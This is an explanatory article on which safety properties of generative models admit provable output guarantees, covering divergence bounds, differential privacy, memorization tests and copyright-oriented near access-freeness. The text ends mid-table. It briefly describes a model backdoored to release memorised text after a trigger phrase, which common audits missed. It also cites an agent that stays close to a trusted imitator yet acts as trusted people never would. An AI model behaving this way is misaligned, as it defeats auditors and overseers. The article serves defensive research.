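# Which Safety Properties of Generative Models Can Have Provable Output Guarantees

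## What a provable guarantee about a model's outputs says

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, code or other material in response to a request, called a prompt. Developers build one by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs resemble a very large collection of examples, called the training data. The same prompt can produce different outputs because the model picks each output at random, with some far more likely than others. Some possible outputs are unwelcome, such as a page of someone's novel copied word for word, a private telephone number from the training data, code with a planted flaw, or instructions for making a weapon.

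Developers mostly learn how often a model produces unwanted output by testing it. For some kinds of unwanted output, a theorem can put an upper limit on the probability that holds even for prompts nobody has tried. Such a limit is called an output guarantee. The theorems come from work on privacy, copyright and cryptography, and many of them rest on the same short inequality.

### Models, outputs and unwanted sets

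A model p gives each prompt x a probability distribution over outputs, and p(y | x) is the probability of output y when the prompt is x. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) describes models of text, images and program code this way. A language model writes its answer in tokens, pieces of text about a word long, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Anyone who can run the model and see the token probabilities can therefore compute p(y | x) for any particular y.

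An unwanted behaviour is a set U of outputs. If the worry is that a model will copy a certain poem, U contains the poem and every text substantially similar to it. The probability of the behaviour on prompt x, written p(U | x), is the sum of p(y | x) over all y in U. This sum is usually infeasible to compute exactly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the size of this space as one reason nobody can in general compute the exact probability of a harmful answer.

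One way around this is to compare p with a reference model q that, for some good reason, almost never produces anything in U. For example, its developers may have trained it without the poem. If p stays close enough to q, then p will rarely produce the poem either. The hard part is choosing the right definition of "close".

### Three measures of distance

The total variation distance between p and q is half the sum of |p(y | x) − q(y | x)| over all outputs y. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any one set of outputs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q is the average of the logarithm of p(y | x) / q(y | x) over outputs drawn from p. The max divergence is the largest value of this logarithm over all outputs that p can produce. With base-2 logarithms, both divergences are measured in bits, and one bit corresponds to a factor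 of two in the probability ratio.

The table compares two deployed models with one reference, on a single prompt with three possible outputs.

| | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harmless answer 1 | 0.600 | 0.631 | 0.600 |
| Probability of harmless answer 2 | 0.399 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Probability of copied text | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Total variation from reference | 0 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
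| KL divergence from reference | 0 | 0.003 bits | 0.117 bits |
| Max divergence from reference | 0 | 0.07 bits | 5 bits |

Models A and B have the same total variation distance from the reference, but Model B copies 32 times as often as the reference, while Model A copies no more often than the reference. Total variation limits only how much a model can add to the reference probability, and for rare harms an addition of that size is far too much. Vyas and colleagues give the example of two models at a distance of 0.01, where the entire difference is verbatim copying. They observe that a 1% loss of quality may be tolerable, but copying in 1% of answers very likely is not.

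KL divergence does register the difference between A and B, but weakly, because copying is still rare in B and the average dilutes it. How much a KL limit lets through follows from an inequality that *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, sets out for events with two outcomes. If an event has probability α under the reference and η under the deployed model, the KL divergence is at least

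η log(η/α) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − α)).

If α = 10^-12 and the KL divergence may be at most one bit, solving for η gives about 3%. An event that the reference would produce once in a trillion answers can therefore appear in about one of every 33. A limit of one bit on max divergence would allow at most two in a trillion. The same weakness affects attempts to keep an AI agent safe by keeping it close to a model of trusted human behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves that an agent can have little KL divergence from an imitator of trusted people and still act as those people never would.

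Vyas and colleagues show that a limit on KL divergence becomes useful for rare events if the log-ratio stays near its average except with some small probability δ. The resulting bound is much like the one for max divergence, with δ added. This condition is worth checking wherever a method's guarantee is stated in KL divergence. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses KL divergence to state its guarantee that a language model stays near another model trained only on openly licensed text.

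Max divergence is the strongest of the three measures, followed by KL divergence and then total variation. KL and max divergence are the Rényi divergences of orders one and infinity, and *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) shows that Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises. A limit on max divergence therefore also limits KL divergence, and a limit on KL divergence limits total variation by Pinsker's inequality. A limit on a weaker measure does not limit a stronger one. Sason (2015) notes in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence* that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation while their KL divergence is arbitrarily large.

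### The event bound

Suppose the max divergence of p from q on prompt x is at most k bits. Then for any set U of outputs,

p(U | x) ≤ 2^k · q(U | x).

The proof takes two lines:

1. By the definition of max divergence, p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · q(y | x) for every output y.
2. Add up both sides over all y in U.

Vyas and colleagues call this the event bound. Suppose the reference produces the unwanted output with probability 10^-12. With 10 bits of divergence, the bound is 1,024 times that, so the deployed model produces the output with probability at most about 10^-9. With 40 bits, the bound is 1.1 × 10^12 times the reference probability, or about 1.1. No probability exceeds 1, so the theorem still holds but rules nothing out.

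For a behaviour with probability 10^-12 under the reference model, the limit reaches 1 and gives no protection once k is about 39.9 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 10^12. Each bit of divergence doubles the limit, so whether a value of k is large or small depends on how rare the behaviour is under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives each token of a 100-token passage a probability of 1/8. The whole passage then has probability 2^-300, and a divergence of 40 bits raises the limit only to 2^-260, which is still negligible.

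### Differential privacy as the same kind of bound

Differential privacy (DP) makes this comparison one level up, between runs of the procedure that produces the model. Let M be a randomised training procedure, which takes a dataset and returns a model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one unit of data, and for every set S of possible results,

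Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ = 0, this is the event bound, with the result of training without the unit as the reference. The two datasets are interchangeable in the definition, so the bound also holds with their roles swapped. Privacy researchers use natural logarithms, so ε corresponds to k = ε · log₂e, or about 1.44ε bits. An ε of 1 allows an event's probability to differ by a factor of up to 2.7 between the two datasets, and an ε of 8, or 11.5 bits, allows a factor of nearly 3,000. The ten bits in the earlier example correspond to an ε of 6.9.

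Even a very small δ can account for most of the limit on a rare event's probability. If ε = 2, δ = 10^-10 and the reference probability is 10^-12, the limit is 1.07 × 10^-10, and nearly all of it comes from δ. Reducing ε cannot bring the limit below δ.

The definition concerns trained models, but the guarantee extends to their outputs. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes any generation after training as post-processing, a computation that does not use the training data again and so cannot weaken the protection. For any prompt and any set U, the probability of an output in U is at most e^ε times what it would have been if the unit had not been in the training data, plus δ. This probability covers both the noise in training and the random choice of an answer, so a limit of one in a billion makes a training run whose model leaks freely very improbable but does not rule it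 out. Near access-freeness, which Vyas and colleagues propose, instead keeps the outputs of one particular model within k bits of those of a model trained without a given work, and it allows the weights to contain the whole training set.

What counts as "one unit" is a choice. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *unit of privacy* as "the choice of definition for neighboring datasets". That wording is adapted from an older textbook via *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). A unit may be a sequence of tokens, a document, or everything that one person wrote. If the unit is a document, the guarantee for a person whose address appears in 50 documents is weaker than the quoted ε suggests.

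Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, turn the definition into a rule about secrets. An attacker questions the trained model as much as they like and then hands in a list of m guesses. Let κ be the best chance of success for someone with the same background knowledge and no access to a model trained on the secret. Under (ε, δ)-DP the attacker succeeds with probability at most e^ε · κ + δ. If δ = 0, the risk stays below a chosen level τ (of one half or less) whenever the secret's min-entropy, the number of bits of unpredictability in its likeliest value, is at least

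ε · log₂e + log₂(m/τ).

For ε = 8, a thousand guesses and a tolerated risk of one in a thousand, the sum is 31.5 bits. A random ten-digit number is safe because it has 33.2 bits, which is more than the sum. A random nine-digit number has only 29.9 bits and is not safe, since Che and colleagues construct procedures that satisfy DP but reveal such secrets more often than the tolerated rate.

### For every prompt, on average, or about how the model was made

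Similar-looking guarantees can differ in what they cover. An event bound with a fixed k for all x holds for every prompt, including those written by an attacker. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) defines certificates of this form, which keep the probability of a forbidden response below a stated number for all inputs.

Failed attacks cannot establish such a claim, however many are tried. In *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, a lecture on guarantees in machine learning, Szyller (2026) grants that attacks are useful for finding bugs and flawed assumptions, but argues that a failed attack provides no bound, because treating it as one assumes that no attacker will ever be better than the tester. Che and colleagues built a model that releases a memorised text word for word after one reserved trigger phrase, and the audits that practitioners commonly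 run did not detect this.

Other guarantees hold on average over prompts. Researchers measure failures on a sample of prompts and infer, with a stated confidence, the failure rate across the distribution the sample came from. The certificate in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) requires that the generating model's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and distribution of prompts stay the same between certification and deployment. The distribution may include adversarial prompts, but future attackers have to resemble the sampled ones. An average failure rate of one in a thousand could mean that one prompt in every thousand fails every time, and an attacker who finds such a prompt can send it repeatedly. *BEAVER* (2025) gives deterministic bounds for each individual prompt and statistical figures for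 a distribution, based on 300 sampled prompts per task.

A test that finds no failures on randomly drawn prompts supports a weak claim of this average kind. If n independent trials show no failure, the failure rate under the same distribution is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A million trials without a failure therefore give a limit of three in a million, and a limit of 10^-9 would take three billion trials. *VaultGemma* (2025), the report on a language model that Google trained with DP, includes both a theorem and a test. The testers took roughly a million training samples, prompted the model with 50 tokens of each, and looked for the next 50. They detected no memorization, which is good evidence about prompts of that form. The DP guarantee covers prompts of every form, but its bound is looser and applies only to a fixed unit of privacy.

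DP is also a claim about how the model was made, so testing the finished model fails for a more basic reason. The definition compares two training runs, one with the unit and one without, but a tester who can only query the released model sees the result of only one. Che and colleagues prove that two training procedures can release identical models in the run that took place yet differ almost as much as possible in how much they depend on the protected text. Evidence therefore has to come from the training itself. Szyller lists cryptographic methods for supplying it, such as commitments that fix the data beforehand and proofs that a computation ran as specified. These methods show what was done in training, but they limit outputs only if a further theorem, like the one for DP, connects the procedure to the outputs. Szyller also notes that secure hardware can attest to the code it ran even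 when bad inputs produce bad outputs.

### What a bound for every prompt needs

The event bound has few requirements, and a guarantee for every prompt must meet all of them. One is a definite unwanted set U or, for DP, a definite unit of data. Nobody has to recognise the members of U, because the proof adds up probabilities over U and does not depend on knowing whether a given output belongs to it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) relies on this. Its limit holds for every unsafe set at once, known or unknown, so it covers hidden messages and planted code flaws that no inspection of the output could reveal.

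Other methods depend on a classifier, a second model that sorts outputs into safe and unsafe. *BarrierSteer* (2026) steers a model's internal states towards a region that a classifier has learned to label as safe. The paper disclaims any worst-case guarantee, because that would require a perfect classifier. *C-SafeGen* (2026) defines the risk of an output as one minus the probability that its guardrail model gives to the label "safe", so its guarantee applies to the guardrail's scores. Some harms cannot be defined as a set of outputs. Kalai and colleagues mention unequal treatment of social groups, which shows only across many answers, and harm that builds up over several interactions.

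The guarantee also needs a reference model that rarely produces the behaviour on the prompt in question. Vyas and colleagues consider the prompt "print the following text" followed by the protected text. Even a model that was never trained on the work will print it, so q(U | x) is close to 1 and the bound rules nothing out. They regard this as the right result because the user supplied the text. Emde and colleagues avoid the problem by never showing the prompt to their reference model, so no wording can raise the probabilities it assigns. In both cases the factor 2^k is proved, but the rarity of U under the reference usually rests on an argument or an estimate. For example, Emde and colleagues cannot list every forbidden response, so they evaluate their certificate on a finite sample.

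The divergence, in bits, then has to be smaller than that rarity by a margin large enough to cover the number of times people will use the model. Over N uses, the probability of at least one failure is at most N times the limit for a single use. Emde and colleagues calculate that a system answering ten requests a second, whose owner can tolerate one forbidden response a year, needs a limit of about 10^-9 per request. This limit has to cover the whole forbidden set, but their certificate limits the probability of each forbidden response separately. If the set had a million members, each of those limits might have to be a million times lower. At ten requests a second, a reference probability of 10^-12 for the whole set and a divergence of ten bits would allow about one failure every three years.

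## Differentially private training and private answers as limits on memorization

The event bound suits memorization well. The unwanted set is a particular passage and its near-copies, and the reference is the model that the same training would have produced without that passage. Differential privacy limits how far the model can differ from this reference, either by adding noise during training or by protecting each answer.

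### How researchers measure memorization

The usual test for memorization takes 100 tokens of training text, prompts the model with the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50. In the older version, the model picks the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding), and the result is yes or no. The newer version computes the probability that the model produces the last 50 tokens exactly when it samples at random, as it would in normal use. Computing this probability takes only one run of the model over the passage.

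In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured this probability for 14 models with downloadable weights and 200 books. They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters and counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. To reach that threshold, the 50 tokens need a typical probability of about 87% each. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B memorized about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 books, but this average is a poor guide to individual books. For the first Harry Potter novel, passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the text, and passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43%. Given only the opening words of the first chapter, the model generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.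 For *Sandman Slim*, by one of the authors who sued Meta, the coverage at 1% was 0.4%.

Exact matching also misses near-copies. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of continuations that differ from the original by at most five token edits. Estimating this sum by sampling can take about 100,000 answers per passage. They instead add up only the likeliest continuations found by a search, which gives a proven lower bound on the sum and takes about as much computation as generating 20 answers. They tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its training data. Greedy decoding extracted 0.61% of them, the probability test 1.42%, and the test that includes near-copies 2.57%. An output guarantee should therefore cover near-copies, and the event bound already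 does because it holds for any set of outputs.

A continuation can also be likely because it is easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares training passages with similar text that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training ended. OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.5% of ten-token continuations from its training data, but the same test wrongly flagged about 1.8% of unseen ones. For 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so long matches are good evidence of memorization, unlike short ones.

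The same paper pairs books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors. After the researchers removed quotations from older texts, no 50-token passage in the later books had a probability above a ceiling that ranged from 10^-27 to 10^-21, depending on the book. These ceilings roughly indicate the reference probability in the event bound, which is the probability of a passage under a model not trained on it. By this standard, the model has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but someone limited to 100,000 tries per passage could reliably extract only 12.3% of the book.

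All these tests start from training text, which most users do not supply. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched the complete training data of three open models for matches to their outputs. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, 0.4% to 2.8% of outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, compared with 9.0% to 13.6% when the prompt was the start of a training document. With no prompt, 41.4% of OLMo 3 32B's outputs contained such a run, mostly code and coding exercises. The text in these long matches usually occurred many times in the training data.

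### Training with noise, step by step

In each step of ordinary training, the program computes a gradient for each example in a batch. The gradient has one number per weight and shows how to change the weights to make that example more probable. The program then moves the weights along the average gradient. A single unusual example can have a large gradient and strongly affect the trained weights.

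DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, limits that trace. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, use a general form of it, which works as follows:

1. The program draws a batch at random, so that each example has only a small chance of entering it.
2. It computes each example's gradient separately and shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length. This is called clipping, and the examples below use a length of 1.
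3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random Gaussian noise to every number in the sum, and uses the noisy result to update the weights.
4. After the planned number of steps, software called a privacy accountant computes the total ε for a chosen δ from the noise level, the chance of entering a batch and the number of steps.

The effect of one example on one step is easy to calculate. Consider the noisy sum along the direction of that example's gradient, after subtracting everything the other examples contribute. Without the example, the result follows a bell curve centred on 0, and with it the curve is centred on 1 at most. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the result is t, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is

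(2t − 1) / (2σ²).

Google's *VaultGemma* used σ = 0.614. At this σ, a result of t = 1 is 3.8 times as likely with the example as without it. This ratio has no upper limit because t can be arbitrarily large, but very large values of t are extremely improbable, and δ accounts for them.

Sampling batches at random reduces the ratio much further. If an example enters a given batch with probability r, the ratio at t = 1 falls from 3.8 to 1 + r(3.8 − 1). VaultGemma's training data contained 13 trillion tokens in sequences of 1,024, and its batches averaged 517,989 sequences, so r is about 1 in 24,500 and the ratio is about 1.0001. The privacy accountant combines 100,000 such steps.

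The noise also slows learning. VaultGemma has about a billion weights, and noise of 0.614 in each adds up to a random vector about 19,000 long. This length grows with the square root of the number of weights. The sum of 517,989 clipped gradients would be at most 517,989 long, if they all pointed the same way, but they mostly do not. A bigger batch makes the useful part of the sum larger relative to the noise.

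### What ε = 2 guarantees

VaultGemma's stated guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10, and its unit of privacy is one 1,024-token sequence. Suppose one sequence contains a random nine-digit number. A model trained without that sequence produces the number only by chance, with probability 10^-9. Since e² is about 7.4, the trained model produces it with probability at most 7.4 × 10^-9 plus δ, or about 7.5 × 10^-9.

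If m sequences contain the number, group privacy applies. The proof removes the copies one at a time, and each removal multiplies the limit by e^ε and adds another δ. For a secret with reference probability κ, the result is

e^(mε) · κ + δ · (e^(mε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

The table gives this limit for the nine-digit number and for a random 128-bit cryptographic key. A model without the data would guess the key with probability 3 × 10^-39.

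| Sequences containing the secret | Limit for a nine-digit number | Limit for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 × 10^-9 | 1.1 × 10^-10 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^-8 | 9.2 × 10^-10 |
| 5 | 2.2 × 10^-5 | 3.8 × 10^-7 |
| 7 | 0.0012 | 2.1 × 10^-5 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.008 |
| 11 | none | 0.06 |
| 12 | none | 0.46 |
| 13 | none | none |

With ten copies, the theorem limits the probability that the model reveals the nine-digit number only to about one half, and with 11 it guarantees nothing. The key is much harder to guess, but its guarantee extends only to 12 copies, because at 13 the δ term alone exceeds 1.

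These limits are derived from only the published ε and δ and are probably very pessimistic. Copies of a secret rarely appear in the same batch, so a privacy accountant can often be used to prove much lower limits for a group from the noise level and batch probabilities. But the VaultGemma report states its guarantee only for single sequences.

VaultGemma's guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units, so it is weaker for duplicated text. The developers drew documents from sources of differing quality and could include the same document up to seven times, although for most sources they included it fewer than three times. A nine-digit number on a single web page could therefore appear in seven units, which would weaken the limit from one in 130 million to about one in 800. The developers also packed short documents together and split long ones, so a sequence may hold several documents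 or only part of one.

The value of δ is also large for this much data. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so a procedure that published each sequence in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition and publish about 1.4 sequences on average. DP-SGD does not behave this way, because its δ comes from rare draws of the noise, but the stated numbers alone do not rule out such publication.

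### What VaultGemma gave up

VaultGemma's developers also tested for approximate copies, which could differ from the original by up to 10%. They found none, while every version of Gemma trained without DP had a detectable rate of memorization. For the prompts tested, this result is much better than what the theorem guarantees for text that appears many times in the training data.

Training with DP made VaultGemma less accurate. The table compares it with Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without DP, and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

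| Percentage correct | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

According to the report, VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. Some of the gap to Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older architecture and training recipe, not from privacy. The largest relative drop is on factual questions.

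More computing power alone does not close such a gap. McKenna and colleagues trained language models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters (weights) at 18 noise levels, and fitted curves that predict the error for other combinations of model size, data and privacy. With 100 million people contributing one sequence each and ε = 1, the error barely falls beyond about 10^20 arithmetic operations, at which point the best model has 114 million parameters. Only more data or a larger ε then helps. With 10^22 operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training.

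McKenna and colleagues estimate that optimally training a private model with a billion parameters could require data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10^23 operations. VaultGemma reached that size with a smaller ε partly because its privacy guarantee applies to individual sequences instead of people, and it had 12.7 billion sequences.

Google described *VaultGemma* at its release as the largest open model trained from scratch with DP, and it was still the standard example in 2026. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a talk by one of VaultGemma's developers, cites it as proof that DP works at production scale, then discusses the more common task of adapting an existing model to a company's own data. Using DP only for this last stage reduces accuracy much less than using it throughout, but it protects only the company's data. The model can still repeat whatever it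 memorized in earlier training.

### Private answers from unprotected models

If users see a model's answers but not its weights, a developer can train without noise and protect each answer instead. According to *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Dwork and Feldman formalised this approach as private prediction in 2018. A text answer needs protection at every token. Language models already choose tokens at random, and several methods use this randomness as the noise that DP requires.

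One family of methods splits the private data into separate parts and trains a model on each. SubMix, one such system, mixes the resulting models' predictions. Each person's data affects only one model, but that model could still give a secret a high probability when the others give it almost none. SubMix therefore has to limit how far each model's predictions differ from those of a public model, which was not trained on the private data.

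Suppose there are n models, and the system adjusts each one's token probabilities until they are within a factor f of the public model's. It then averages the n distributions and samples a token. In the worst case, one person's data moves one model from the bottom of its permitted range to the top while all the others stay at the bottom. The probability of a token then changes by a factor of at most

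1 + (f² − 1)/n.

With 100 models and f = 2, the factor is 1.03, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.03 per token. Adding this up over all tokens gives ε = 3 for an answer of 100 tokens and ε = 30 for one of 1,000. To keep the total at 3 over 1,000 tokens, the system would have to reduce f to about 1.14, and the private models could then hardly influence the text. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* describes the same problem in PMixED, a later system of this kind, which has to move its output closer to the public model as the number of tokens grows.

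Another family of methods puts private documents into the prompts of a single model, one document per prompt. Each of the B prompts produces a score for every possible next token. The system limits each score to between −c and c, adds up the scores for each token, divides the sum by B and samples a token with probability proportional to e raised to the result. Removing one document changes each token's result by at most c/B. The numerator and denominator of a token's probability therefore each change by a factor of at most e^(c/B), so ε is at most 2c/B per token. With 100 documents and c = 10, that is 0.2 per token, or 20 for a 100-token answer.

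The privacy loss falls if the system measures scores relative to a public model's prediction, because private and public scores are usually similar and c can be small. With c = 1, the same answer would have ε = 2. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to producing artificial data with DP, reports that centring the limits on the public prediction greatly reduces the privacy loss and makes much smaller batches of documents workable. The guide also describes a method that first checks whether the public and private predictions agree, and uses privacy budget on the private one only if they do not. Most words in a sentence are predictable without any private data, so the privacy loss can depend on how much private information the text contains instead of on its length.

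Private prediction uses some of the privacy budget for every token it generates, while private fine-tuning uses the budget only once, during training. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) lists this among its method's limitations. A service that answers questions indefinitely must eventually exhaust any fixed budget. Private prediction's guarantee also fails if someone obtains the weights, which may contain the private data word for word.

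Many companies use a program that retrieves relevant documents from a database for each question. *ScoreShield* (2026) protects the similarity scores that the program uses to choose them. In a test with one 12-billion-parameter model, no setting gave both useful retrieval and a meaningful privacy guarantee. Accuracy was 55.5% with ordinary retrieval. With private retrieval, it was 39.4% at ε = 1 and 40.4% at ε = 10, both below the baseline of 46.4%. Accuracy recovered to 52.3% at ε = 100, but e^100 is about 3 × 10^43, so that guarantee offers little protection even for a secret as hard to guess as a 128-bit key.

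### Secrets that do not fit in one unit

Every figure so far depends on what counts as one unit of data. Brown, Lee and colleagues argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that no choice of unit matches what people mean by a secret. If someone messages a few friends about an illness, the friends may discuss it in their own messages without repeating the original words. Removing the first message, or everything that person wrote, would leave the information in the data. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models on text that its writers meant for the public.

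Using a larger unit partly addresses this objection. The experiments in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) use each user as the unit for emails from the energy company Enron, and each example as the unit for web pages about mathematics. With users as units, the guarantee holds however often one person repeats a secret in their own messages. But if 11 colleagues quote it, 11 units contain it, and at ε = 2 the published numbers would again give no guarantee for a nine-digit secret.

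Larger units also make training harder, because there are fewer of them. McKenna and colleagues advise developers to choose the unit carefully and note that protecting whole users may be necessary. Their curves show how much harder this could make training, since the amount of data would then be the number of people. VaultGemma's 12.7 billion sequences outnumber the people alive today, so a model that protected each person with the same ε and δ would have far fewer units to learn from.

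Another reply is that information that appears in many places is usually not secret. This is often true, and it explains why a DP model can learn common facts while hiding rare ones. But it fails for a home address that a crowd reposts to harass someone. It also fails for copyright, because popular books appear all over the web in quotations and pirated copies, and some of them are the books that models memorize best. Removing duplicates before training helps with exact copies but misses the same secret in different words. How far DP can protect against copying depends on copyright law as well as mathematics.

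The objection therefore limits what a developer can claim. DP gives a guarantee against leaking anything that depends on one unit or a few, but it does not guarantee that a model will not reveal a fact about a person, because other people may have written about that fact.

### Rare facts

The other objection is that a model may need to memorize to be accurate, as Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). In many kinds of data, a large share of examples belong to small groups that appear only once or twice in the training set. A learner that ignores a lone example will do badly on later cases of the same kind. It cannot distinguish in advance between lone examples that represent a real group and those that are mistakes, so the most accurate learner has to fit nearly all of them. How much DP reduces accuracy then depends on how many of the cases that matter belong to these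 groups.

The DP inequality directly implies the same conclusion. Suppose the population of a village appears in only one training sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would guess it correctly once in a thousand tries. With ε = 2, the trained model gives the right answer with probability at most 0.74% plus δ. The same bound applies to a private telephone number that is equally hard to guess, so the guarantee keeps both facts out of the model's answers.

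Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and measured what share of the statements the real articles supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5% and Gemma 3 1B scored 50.4%. The older GPT-2 XL, which almost certainly never saw the articles, scored 39.1%. Gemma 2 2B, which has twice VaultGemma's parameters but the same mix of training data, scored 50.3%, so differences in data do not explain the gap.

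The DP models made false statements about things they had failed to learn, rather than leaving them out. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to flatter probability distributions, in which noise moves some probability from the right word to wrong ones. They also fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, on articles about AI products that did not exist when its original training data was collected. Without DP, 37.7% of its statements were supported, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 brought no measurable gain.

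In a further experiment they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and varied how often each appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 it learned nothing even with 60. If each appearance counts as one unit, group privacy sets no limit for 60 copies at ε = 13, so the noise suppressed far more than the theorem guarantees. This extra suppression helps protect secrets but also hinders the learning of facts. The thresholds come from a small model and five facts at each frequency, so they should not be applied to larger training runs. VaultGemma, trained at ε = 2, still answered some factual questions, helped by very large batches that made the noise relatively small.

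One reply to Feldman is to train on rare public facts without DP and use DP only for private data. This appears to work, since Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what a model had already learned. However, the public text has no guarantee, including any personal details in it. Another option is to keep rare facts in a database and look them up when needed, which avoids the problem if the database is public. If it is private, the retrieval program needs protection too, and the ScoreShield results show how much that can reduce accuracy.

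Neither approach helps with a rare fact that is itself private, such as one patient's unusual reaction to a drug. The doctor treating that patient needs the answer, but a stranger should not get it. A DP guarantee with a small ε limits the probability of that answer for every prompt, including the doctor's. To give the doctor the answer, a hospital has to keep the record outside the DP model and control who can read it.

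## Keeping outputs close to a model that never saw the work

Differential privacy with a small ε hides rare facts along with secrets. Preventing copyright infringement requires less, because copyright protects the wording of a work but not its facts or ideas, and a few copied words are usually too short to matter. Vyas and colleagues designed near access-freeness (NAF) for this narrower aim, which allows a much larger divergence from the reference model. With a budget of 20 bits, a model can confidently state a fact that the reference model would produce once in a thousand tries, since that takes about 10 bits. Copying a 100-token passage can take hundreds of bits, so it stays extremely unlikely.

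### The definition

To prove infringement in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Similarity by chance does not infringe. NAF turns this into a comparison between models. A function called safe assigns to each protected work C a model trained without access to C. A model p is k-NAF if, for every prompt x and every work C,

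Δ(p(· | x) ‖ safe_C(· | x)) ≤ k,

where Δ is either the max divergence or the KL divergence. With max divergence, the event bound applies to the set of all outputs substantially similar to C.

The most direct safe function returns a model retrained without C, which requires a separate training run for every work. Vyas and colleagues also suggest a model trained only on data older than C, or one trained on a small collection whose licences people have checked. They treat C as a single piece, such as one painting, rather than an artist's whole output, because copyright does not cover style.

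Unlike DP, which limits changes in both directions, NAF allows p to make an output much rarer than the reference does, so an algorithm can remove suspicious outputs. NAF also differs from DP in that it limits only outputs, not weights, and needs no added noise.

DP is the stricter condition. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* that an ε-DP training procedure yields NAF with k equal to ε (in the same units) for every prompt, without reference to any particular safe model. They note that k ranges from about 10 to 1,000 in the original NAF experiments, and doubt that NAF has a clear advantage over DP at values that large. But they conclude from their own experiments that using DP to obtain NAF greatly reduces accuracy.

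### Sampling from what two models share

Retraining for every work is impractical, but two models are enough if each work appears only once in the data. The algorithm CP-Δ divides the dataset into two halves and trains a model on each, q₁ and q₂. Whichever half contains a given work, the other model never saw it. For each prompt, CP-Δ then samples an output y with probability

p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x),

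where Z(x) is the sum of the minima over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A text that only one model has memorized gets the low probability that the other model gives it. The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. The smaller of two numbers a and b is (a + b − |a − b|)/2. Adding this up over all outputs gives Z = 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between q₁ and q₂.
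2. The minimum is never larger than either probability, so p(y | x) ≤ qᵢ(y | x)/Z for both models.
3. The max divergence of p from each model is therefore at most log₂(1/Z), which gives k ≤ −log₂(1 − TV).

The bound holds against both models, so nobody needs to know which half of the training data contains a given work. Vyas and colleagues illustrate it with two models that each output a different memorized text half the time and otherwise behave identically.

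| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller value | CP-Δ |
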